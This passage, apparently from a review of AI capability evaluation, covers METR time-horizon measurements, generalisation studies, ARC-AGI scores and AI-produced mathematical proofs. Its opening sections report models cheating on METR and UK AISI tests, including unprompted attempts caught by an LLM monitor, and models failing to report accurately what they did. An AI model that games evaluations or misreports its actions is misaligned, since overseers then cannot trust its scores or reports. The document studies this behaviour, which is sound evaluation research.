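| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, but that may be too low because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, and gives a result far above 16 hours, the longest time METR trusts the suite to measure.

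Dropping the attempts follows Harding and Sharadin's advice to judge a model only on outputs that are attempts at the task. As they foresaw, it may also leave too little evidence. Several of the long tasks that would have been most informative had no honest attempts left. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on results from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This inference is reasonable but indirect. OpenAI, the model's developer, supplied the benchmark results, and the trend cannot show whether a particular model departs from it. OpenAI also had the right to approve the text before publication, although METR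 said it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case of a general problem. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a search for cheating in the institute's cybersecurity tests. Another language model read the full record of each attempt and flagged actions that the rules did not allow. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. More capable models did not try consistently more or less often, and AISI suspects that the details of training matter more than ability.

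AISI treats its rates as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss cases. It reviews the records by hand before publishing a capability result, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published scores. Asking the models would not be enough, because they did not reliably report what they had done. In these tests the model's job is to break into a simulated system, so the rates could be quite different on, say, mathematics problems.

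### METR's newest measurements

METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they consider those capabilities increasingly hard to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task the leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

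A week is far beyond the old limit of 16 hours, but the one-week figure is approximate. If the new tasks' estimated lengths are as uncertain as the older suite's, a task listed at 40 hours could plausibly take from ten hours to four weeks.

The update also includes tasks that software cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI and METR's researchers judged the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a week on automatically checked tasks therefore does not establish that a model can do a week of research in general.

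### Predicting success from the demands of a task

The time horizon reduces difficulty to a single number, so it cannot explain why a model succeeds at one four-hour task and fails at another. ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), a method published in Nature in April 2026, uses 18 dimensions instead. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, divides them into three groups. The first covers basic abilities, such as attention and reasoning, and the second covers areas of knowledge. The third covers features that make a question harder regardless of its subject, which are its length, how unusual it is and how hard the answer is to guess.

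For each dimension, a written guide describes what a task at each level demands. A language model, GPT-4o in the main version, uses these guides to rate every test question, and the researchers compared its ratings with people's. A logic puzzle about trains might need a high level of reasoning and almost no specialist knowledge, while a question about a rare drug interaction might need the reverse.

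The model under study then answers the rated questions. For each dimension, a curve shows its success falling as the demand rises, much as METR's curve falls as tasks take humans longer. Together the curves form an ability profile. A separate statistical model, called an "assessor", predicts the result on a new question. It is trained on the ratings of earlier questions and on whether the language model got them right. The prediction requires only the new question's 18 ratings, so the language model does not have to attempt the question first.

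When applied to existing benchmarks, the ratings show that many of them require abilities their creators did not intend to test. The ratings also suggest why some reports about reasoning conflict. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 additional "reasoning" benchmarks and found that they require very different levels of reasoning. Two teams can therefore reach opposite conclusions about how well a model reasons, and both can be right about the level they tested.

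Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes the predictions as accurate, even for unfamiliar tasks. How impressive a given accuracy is depends on the test. If an AI model answers 90% of the questions correctly, a forecaster who always predicts success is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the questions. Randomness in how the model draws its tokens also limits accuracy, whatever profile the forecast uses. If this randomness means the model succeeds on a certain question in 70% of runs, even the best forecast for a single run will be right only 70% of the time.

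The method's inputs also have weaknesses. Errors in GPT-4o's ratings carry over into the profile and the predictions. Zhou and colleagues accept that any list of abilities reflects the culture of the people who drew it up. Saturation in existing benchmarks also limits a profile built from them, because if a model succeeds at the highest level of demand in the set, there are no failures to show where its limit lies.

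### Why results are hard to repeat

Other researchers often can't check a surprising measurement of a leading language model by repeating it, as they could in most sciences. When METR moved to version 1.1 of its test suite, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

A company that offers a model only through its own service can change it at any time, sometimes without an announcement and often under the same name. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in detail in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* On a test of recognising prime numbers, the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions used in that comparison, so nobody can now investigate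 what changed.

A service such as ChatGPT also contains more than the model, and the company may add hidden instructions to the user's prompt. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a better score comes from the model or from the software around it. METR measured such effects when it replaced its own test software with Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, the estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. Both changes were within the margins of error, but a closer comparison of the task scores showed that GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, did do better with the old software.

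Models with published weights avoid much of this, because anyone with enough computing power can store a copy and run the same version years later. Differences in hardware and software can still alter the output slightly, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to report those as well. Keeping test questions secret protects a benchmark from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test or finding errors in its scoring.

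Some findings can still be checked after a company withdraws a model. If the model wrote a correct proof, anyone can verify the proof, and it remains evidence that the model could produce it at least once. Measuring how often the model would have succeeded on similar problems would require access to the model itself.

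## Whether reasoning carries over to unfamiliar problems

A correct proof shows that a model could solve one problem. Whether it can solve others depends partly on how much they differ from the problems in its training data.

Generalisation is success on problems that differ in a specified way from those in training. Suppose the only probability question in a model's training data is the one about two fair dice and a total of at least 10. The smallest change is to new numbers or names, such as a total of at least 9, or dice thrown by someone called Priya. A longer problem needs the same method but more work, as with ten dice, which have about 60 million outcomes instead of 36. A new combination joins steps that appeared only separately in training, for example by asking how much interest a player could expect to earn on winnings from the dice game. A new kind of problem needs a method that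 the training data do not contain, or requires the solver to work out what the problem is, as in a game without instructions.

A model that had stored the dice solution as a template, with a blank for the total, could solve the problem for a total of at least 9 and still fail with every other change on this list. So a claim that models do or do not generalise means little unless it specifies the kind of change to the problem.

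### Why pattern matching and reasoning are hard to tell apart

Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from one another. Sceptics often say that language models match patterns instead, giving an answer because the question resembles others in their training data.

A model that solves a problem correctly may have worked it out, or it may have adapted the solution to a similar problem in its training data. To rule out the second possibility, a tester would have to search that data, which most leading developers keep secret. The model's written working does not show which it did, because the training data also contain worked solutions that it could imitate.

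The two accounts predict different results when an experimenter changes a problem. A model that reasons should cope with new wording if the logic stays the same and respond correctly to a small change that alters the logic, while a model that relies on resemblance to familiar problems should have trouble with both. But unfamiliar problems are often harder too. Few web pages list every move in the solution to a very long puzzle, so a model that fails on one may have lacked a similar example or been unable to carry out so many steps.

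The difference between reasoning and pattern matching is also partly one of degree. Recognising that a question calls for counting outcomes is a kind of pattern matching, though the pattern is much more abstract than a familiar phrase.

### Word problems and altered riddles

In October 2024, Apple researchers published *GSM-Symbolic*, an early test of how models handle familiar problems with new numbers and names. They turned 100 school-level word problems into templates and generated new versions of each. Every model they tested did worse when the numbers changed. In a further test, they added irrelevant details, which lowered scores by up to 65%. *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's views, gives an example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five are smaller than average. The total is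 190, but a model that subtracts the small kiwis answers 185. The models in the study are now more than two years old, so the figures don't describe current models, but later researchers have used the same method of changing one feature at a time.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) kept a riddle's familiar wording but changed what the problem requires. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

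The researchers wrote 30 such pairs and asked nine models each question ten times, which produced 5,400 answers. They also tested 100 adults at Princeton University, each of whom answered six questions on paper with no time limit. The models were right on 84.9% of the genuine riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people were right on 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles.

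To check for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is the study's best evidence that models were recalling answers, because a general weakness at word problems would not produce opposite effects on the two versions.

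But the comparison with people was uneven. None of the models used a thinking mode, and the prompt asked for a definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The average also hides a large difference between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% across both kinds of question, so even if it solved every genuine riddle, it must have got about 82% of the altered ones right, which is as good as the human result. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that current models lack flexible reasoning, but their data support a narrower claim, that most of these models were often misled by a familiar form when they answered immediately.

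### "The Illusion of Thinking" and longer problems

*The Illusion of Thinking*, from Apple, used four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks. Software checked every move, so the researchers could see where a solution first went wrong.

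"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that answered without extended reasoning. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models had a clear advantage. On large puzzles, both fell to zero accuracy.

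Further results suggested that length alone did not explain the collapse. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much, even though they then only had to follow it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river crossing that takes 11. The Apple team suspected this was because larger river crossings were rare in the training data.

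The best-known reply, Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), found faults in the test. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 disks. At about ten tokens per move, a full list would take some 330,000 tokens, five times the limit. Some outputs stopped early with a note that this was to keep the answer short, and the test counted them as failures. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because under the rules six or more pairs cannot cross in a three-person boat. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the 15-disk solution, several models wrote one correctly, although this is weaker evidence of reasoning because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

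Small errors also add up. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete a ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, in about 36% of attempts. At 99% per move, it would almost never finish. A sharp fall in accuracy on larger puzzles can therefore come from a constant error rate per move, and does not by itself show that the model stops understanding the puzzle at some size.

These objections do not explain all the failures. A ten-disk solution takes only about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit, and the 11-move river crossing was short and solvable. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), repeated the two disputed puzzles with changes. Even when models could solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, they had trouble at around eight disks, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. The evidence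 still shows that mid-2025 models were weak at carrying out long procedures without a slip and that extended working does not help on easy problems, but it does not support the claim of a general collapse in reasoning.

Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system had completed a 20-disk puzzle without an error. For each of the 1,048,575 moves, the system gave a small model the strategy and the current position, asked it for one move, and took repeated votes on the answer. The success belongs to the whole system, and the model did not have to discover the strategy, but the result shows that the number of steps is not in itself a barrier. Newer reasoning models have also solved open mathematical problems (discussed in the next section), so the Apple results do not mark a limit on what such models can do.

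### How a model could learn steps that it can recombine

A model can produce long solutions only if it can combine steps in an order that does not appear in its training data. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) offers a theory of when this happens, which places pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning on a single spectrum. In this theory, a model learns to reason in steps when each next token depends on only a few of the tokens just before it, but has to recognise whole patterns when the next token depends on a long stretch of earlier text.

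The theory treats a solution as a path through a network of points. Each point is a short run of recent tokens, and each link is a permitted next step. Suppose a problem has ten stages with ten possible intermediate results at each, and any result can lead to any result at the next stage. This gives 10 billion complete solutions but only 900 links between neighbouring stages. A model that has learned the 900 links can follow any of the 10 billion paths.

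Nadgir and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many examples this takes. If the examples are complete paths chosen at random, the expected number needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths is at most the number of links divided by ε. In the example above, 900/0.05 = 18,000 solutions would be enough to cover 95% of the paths. They also prove that in some networks the short paths together include every link found in much longer ones, so a model could learn from short solutions how to produce long ones.

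Small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, behaved much as the theory predicts. Some could reproduce over 95% of the paths after training on as few as one in 100 billion of them. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small language model to solve equations. When the training examples restated the current equation after every operation, the model became more accurate and needed fewer examples. Without any restatements, writing out its steps gave it no advantage over answering directly. But the model that restated the equation most often was also more easily disrupted when the researchers inserted an unnecessary operation into its steps. It tended to carry any resulting mistake through to the end.

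To test whether real problems have this structure, they restricted two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, to the question and the most recent part of their own working. With a window less than a tenth as long as the average solution, both models kept at least 90% of their usual accuracy on school mathematics. They kept 80% on harder mathematics and 65% on graduate-level science questions. Much of the working on these tests can therefore proceed one local step at a time. The theory plausibly explains how models handle longer problems and new combinations of familiar steps, but it doesn't explain how a model could find a step that is missing from its training data.

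### Everyday reasoning in models and people

Skill at solving mathematical problems step by step may not carry over to ordinary conversation. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested models on cases where textbook logic and everyday judgement disagree. Standard logic allows the inference from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie", which most people would reject. Conversely, people accept that someone who may have cake or fruit may have cake, but standard formal systems do not allow this inference.

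The researchers wrote 20 questions for each of ten such patterns and tested four reasoning models and three ordinary ones, all with published weights. The models had to say whether a conclusion followed, did not follow or was undetermined. The reasoning models were nearly perfect where formal logic and everyday judgement gave the same answer. Where the two differed, the reasoning models mostly gave the answer of formal logic. In formal logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. The reasoning models accepted such conclusions almost every time. Two of the ordinary models were built from the same base models as two of the reasoning models, and when asked to work step by step, they often gave answers closer to everyday judgement.

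Many of these "failures" are correct by the rules of formal logic, so the study measures which standard a model adopts more than how well it reasons. The results were more informative when Ozeki and colleagues explicitly told the models to use common sense. All of them moved towards everyday judgement, but two reasoning models from OpenAI still sided with formal logic about as often as with common sense. People can usually switch between the two standards when asked, so this suggests a lack of flexibility, at least in models of this size.

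People are not consistent reasoners either, which weakens the case against models. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short questions about everyday situations. Nearly everyone correctly answered that soup on the stove gets warmer when Ali turns on the stove. If the soup is on the table instead, it gets colder, but people and models often answered "warmer". People also judged directions more accurately when a question mentioned a distant city than when it mentioned a nearby painting, though the geometry was the same.

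People were right 71% of the time overall. Across question types, their accuracy correlated closely (0.89) with that of Gemma 4 12B, a small model from Google. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again when they saw it later, and some defended their answers, so the mistakes were not just lapses of attention.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. If so, critics cannot infer from a model's inconsistent answers that it does something fundamentally different from people. But the most human-like model, Gemma 4 12B, scored 61%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, with errors that matched people's less closely. The resemblance may therefore be more typical of weaker models than of language models in general. Similar errors can also have different causes,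 which researchers can investigate in models by examining the network itself.

### New kinds of problem in the ARC-AGI series

The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well a system handles tasks it has not seen before. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to add the one missing square to each incomplete shape. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help much.

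Models took five years to reach the first version's target of 85%, in December 2024. Progress on the second version was faster. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition reached 24%. The best commercial model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%.

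These competition systems run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that uses a Chinese open-weight model and scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Separate agents write and test programs that might reproduce the rule, and another agent revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices, so the score is evidence about the whole system more than about the model.

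The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it takes. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). The next models scored lower, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

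In July, the blog post *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-3, and listed spatial reasoning among the largest gaps between models and people. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. Both figures are accurate, but they were measured under different conditions. The table gives three models' scores on all three versions of ARC-AGI. All its ARC-AGI-3 scores use ARC Prize's standard scaffold.

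| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3, standard scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5 | 95.0 | 62.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 on the second version but only about a quarter as high as Opus 5 on the third. Evidently, a model can be good at inferring a rule from examples on a page without being good at discovering one through play.

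The standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports results with a "provider adapter", which uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window. With the adapter, Astra scored 99.9% in a run that cost about $19,000, while its best standard run cost $26,000. It still scored 96.7% with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting, "none".

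Better memory had already greatly improved the previous model's results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With its reasoning retained and long conversations condensed, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a scaffold from Nvidia. Some of the early failures on ARC-AGI-3 were therefore cases of what Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight. The models could often work out the rules but lost track of what they had learned. As TNW points out, though, the fair comparison between OpenAI's two models is 7.8% with 62.7%, both in the standard scaffold, and better memory features cannot explain that rise.

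ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, since a model might solve a game only after much more trial and error. Astra wrote notes in a compact algebraic shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. It would not have produced such notes for an unfamiliar game by recalling memorised answers.

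The foundation calls Astra a step change but does not claim that it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet thinks progress has been twice as fast as he expected and now expects AGI sooner. Mike Knoop, the foundation's co-founder, says there is not yet enough evidence to call Astra AGI. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was also impressed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he welcomes the model's use of explicit symbolic descriptions, which he has long argued AI needs, but thinks the key unknown is how robust this ability is.

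It is less clear whether the games were still a new kind of problem by September. The test games were secret, but developers had known the format for six months and could practise on the public games. Chollet had predicted in February that scores would rise fast if the large companies targeted the benchmark. OpenAI says that the two scaffold settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that does not cover what Astra trained on. In July, one reader of *Current Limitations of LLMs* had argued that any prominent benchmark attracts special training, so success on it stops being a sign of general ability. The post's author replied that models learn the whole category of problem that a puzzle represents, and that there may be only a few dozen such categories.

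If the format was new only at launch, the scores below 1% are the better measure of how models handled a new kind of problem, though poor memory lowered those scores. Astra's later result shows success on new games of a known kind. This is still much more than solving a familiar problem with new numbers, because the player has to discover each game's own rules.

### Melanie Mitchell's view and its strongest opponents

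Mitchell, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that models achieve a great deal, but argues in The Yale Review that their abilities are "jagged". A person who can do advanced mathematics can almost certainly do simple sums, but a model's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at another. She suspects that models sometimes succeed for the wrong reasons. For example, a network that appeared to recognise skin cancer had partly learned that photographs of malignant growths often include a ruler. She argues that models' strange errors show that whatever internal picture of the world they have is unlike ours.

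Her remedy is better experiments. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" that researchers should study with methods psychologists developed for babies and animals. As one warning, she cites a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. By changing the conditions of the test, investigators discovered that the horse was responding to unintended cues from its questioners.

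Some of Mitchell's opponents base their argument on how models learn. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that predicting text well requires learning about the world and the people the text describes, so training on prediction leads to real understanding. But he said in 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse" than people. His position is therefore compatible with much of what Mitchell observes, and they disagree mainly about whether uneven abilities are a sign that understanding is missing.

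Studdiford and Lupyan raise a different objection, that people also solve one version of a problem and fail on a closely matched one. Mitchell could answer that other humans can at least predict human errors, but Studdiford and Lupyan's results show that some models' errors can be predicted from human ones too. Astra's performance in unfamiliar games also counts against the view that models only retrieve what they have seen. This is less of a problem for Mitchell, who can accept the result and ask whether the same skill appears outside small games with fixed rules. Her case for control experiments is stronger than the case for any permanent limit on models, because the failures that sceptics cite have often disappeared in later models or under fairer conditions.

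### What would separate the hypotheses

To test whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems, researchers could take one with published training data, such as Apertus, remove every example of a certain kind of problem from the data and retrain the model from scratch. If the new model still solved such problems, it could not have retrieved the solutions. If it failed while doing just as well as before on everything else, the original model had probably depended on those examples. Training a large model twice is expensive, so the experiment may be practical only for small models, and the results might not apply to leading ones.

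A cheaper experiment would vary familiarity and difficulty separately. Testers could write pairs of puzzles with the same logic and number of steps, one in a familiar form and the other in a form invented after the model's training ended. A model that uses a general method should do about equally well on both. Its success rate should also fall smoothly as the puzzles get longer, as it would with a small, constant chance of error at each step. A large gap between the two forms, or a sudden drop just beyond the lengths common in training, would point to pattern matching instead.

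The best evidence on new kinds of problem would be a model's first attempt at a format that no developer had seen before the model was finished. The model would need a scaffold that lets it keep what it learns, and people would take the same test, also for the first time. Targeted training could not easily explain a model doing about as well as the people. If the leading models again scored close to zero and then caught up within months, the improvement would look much more like practice on that kind of problem. ARC Prize is already considering what its next benchmark should measure, and first-day scores on that benchmark may be better evidence of generalisation than scores from a year later.

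## Whether models produce original results

Unlike the ARC-AGI games, which their designers already know how to win, an open research problem has no known answer, so a model that solves it cannot have copied a published solution. Models solved many such problems in 2026, including some of the most famous in mathematics. Whether these results are original depends on what "original" means, and the word has at least three meanings.

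### Three senses of "original"

A result is new to the model if neither its training data nor anything it looked up contained it. It is new to the world if nobody had found it before, and new in kind if it rests on a concept or method that is more than a variation on known ones. A schoolchild who works out on her own a quick way to add the numbers from 1 to 100 has an idea that is new to her but not to the world. A mathematician who applies a standard method to an unsolved problem may get a result that is new to the world but not in kind.

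A result that is merely new has little value. There are about 10^60 pairs of 30-digit numbers, so a model that adds a randomly chosen pair is almost certainly doing a sum that nobody has done before.

The direct way to show that a result is new to a model is to search its training data, but outsiders can rarely do this. Training data cannot contain a result that nobody knew, so evidence that a result is new to the world usually shows that it is new to the model too. That evidence consists of a check that the result is correct and a thorough search of the literature, preferably by specialists. The inference fails if someone told the model about an unpublished result. To judge whether a result is new in kind, specialists have to understand it and compare its ideas with earlier ones.

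### The argument that models only recombine

In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together pieces of language from its training data. Applied to research, the argument has three premises:

1. Everything a model has to work with comes from its training text.
2. A system that has only existing text to work with can only recombine pieces of it.
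3. Recombining existing pieces never produces anything original.

The claim about training text is roughly true of a base model. But in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model also learns which of its own attempts pass an automatic check. A model with tools can run new programs or read data that nobody has examined.

Whether the claim that models can only recombine pieces of their training text is true depends on the size of the pieces. If the pieces are whole solutions, the claim is false, because the solution to an open problem is not in the training text. If they are single logical steps, the claim may be true, but it also applies to people. Every formal proof recombines existing steps, because each step applies one of a few fixed rules to earlier statements.

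Recombining existing ideas can probably produce original results. Charles Darwin arrived at natural selection partly by combining Thomas Malthus's account of population growth with what breeders knew about inherited variation. If his theory counts as original, recombination alone doesn't make a model's results unoriginal.

The word "recombination" also leaves out the difficult part, which is finding a combination that works. If a proof has 50 steps and each offers ten plausible choices, there are 10^50 candidates. A computer that had checked a billion every second since the Big Bang would have checked only about 4 × 10^26. A system that finds the proof must be good at judging which combinations are promising.

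A narrower version of the argument could still be true. Some human discoveries introduce a concept that reorganises a field, and others begin when someone chooses a new question or notices something odd in nature. A model could be excellent at combining existing concepts but poor at all three, and researchers can test this empirically.

### The unit-distance problem

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, and grids with a well-chosen spacing do slightly better as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than these grids, and that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows.

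On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. A forum thread by tedsanders, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, quotes the exact result. For infinitely many values of n, the proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. However small δ is, these arrangements have more pairs than any grid once n is large enough.

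People supplied the question, and OpenAI described the solution as autonomous. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the solution came from the company's usual evaluations. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the proof innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and reports that human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes Fields Medalist Tim Gowers calling it a milestone. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself.

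Another Erdős problem was solved at about the same time, after the amateur mathematician Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman, quoted in Nature, compared the AI's approach to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention".

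Neither result was known before. The unit-distance proof used existing ideas from another field, but so does a lot of admired human mathematics. OpenAI's Noam Brown described a different limit, saying that the model was not "building new branches of mathematics".

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, from 2002, is about puzzles in which each variable takes one of k values and each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If all the constraints can hold together, the puzzle is easy to solve by trying each of the k values for one variable and following the links.

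The conjecture is that the problem becomes extremely hard once a few constraints have to fail. Under the conjecture, for any small ε, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which a share 1 − ε of the constraints can hold at once from puzzles in which at most a share ε can. "NP-hard" means that no fast method exists unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

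OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on 6 October 2026, including a proof of a result that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years trying to prove. The proof has a version that the proof-checking program Lean accepts. Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from Moshkovitz, his wife, in *The Mathocalypse*. Proofs in this area typically encode each value as a long string of bits so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few of them. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike the codes specialists had used. She still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code.

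Her judgement is strong evidence that a model has produced something new in kind, but it is one specialist's first impression. She found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and Aaronson wrote that people had understood almost none of the released proofs.

People posed the conjecture, had worked on it for more than two decades, and were still making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when rumours of the AI proof spread in September.

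### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of 1/2. The function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that by the next day, independent mathematicians had verified every step with several proof checkers. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. People have to confirm that the statement in the code is the one they meant, but this is much less work than reading the proof.

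This was joint work. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that his share was larger earlier. The same question came up in September, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper lists OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and models produced it together.

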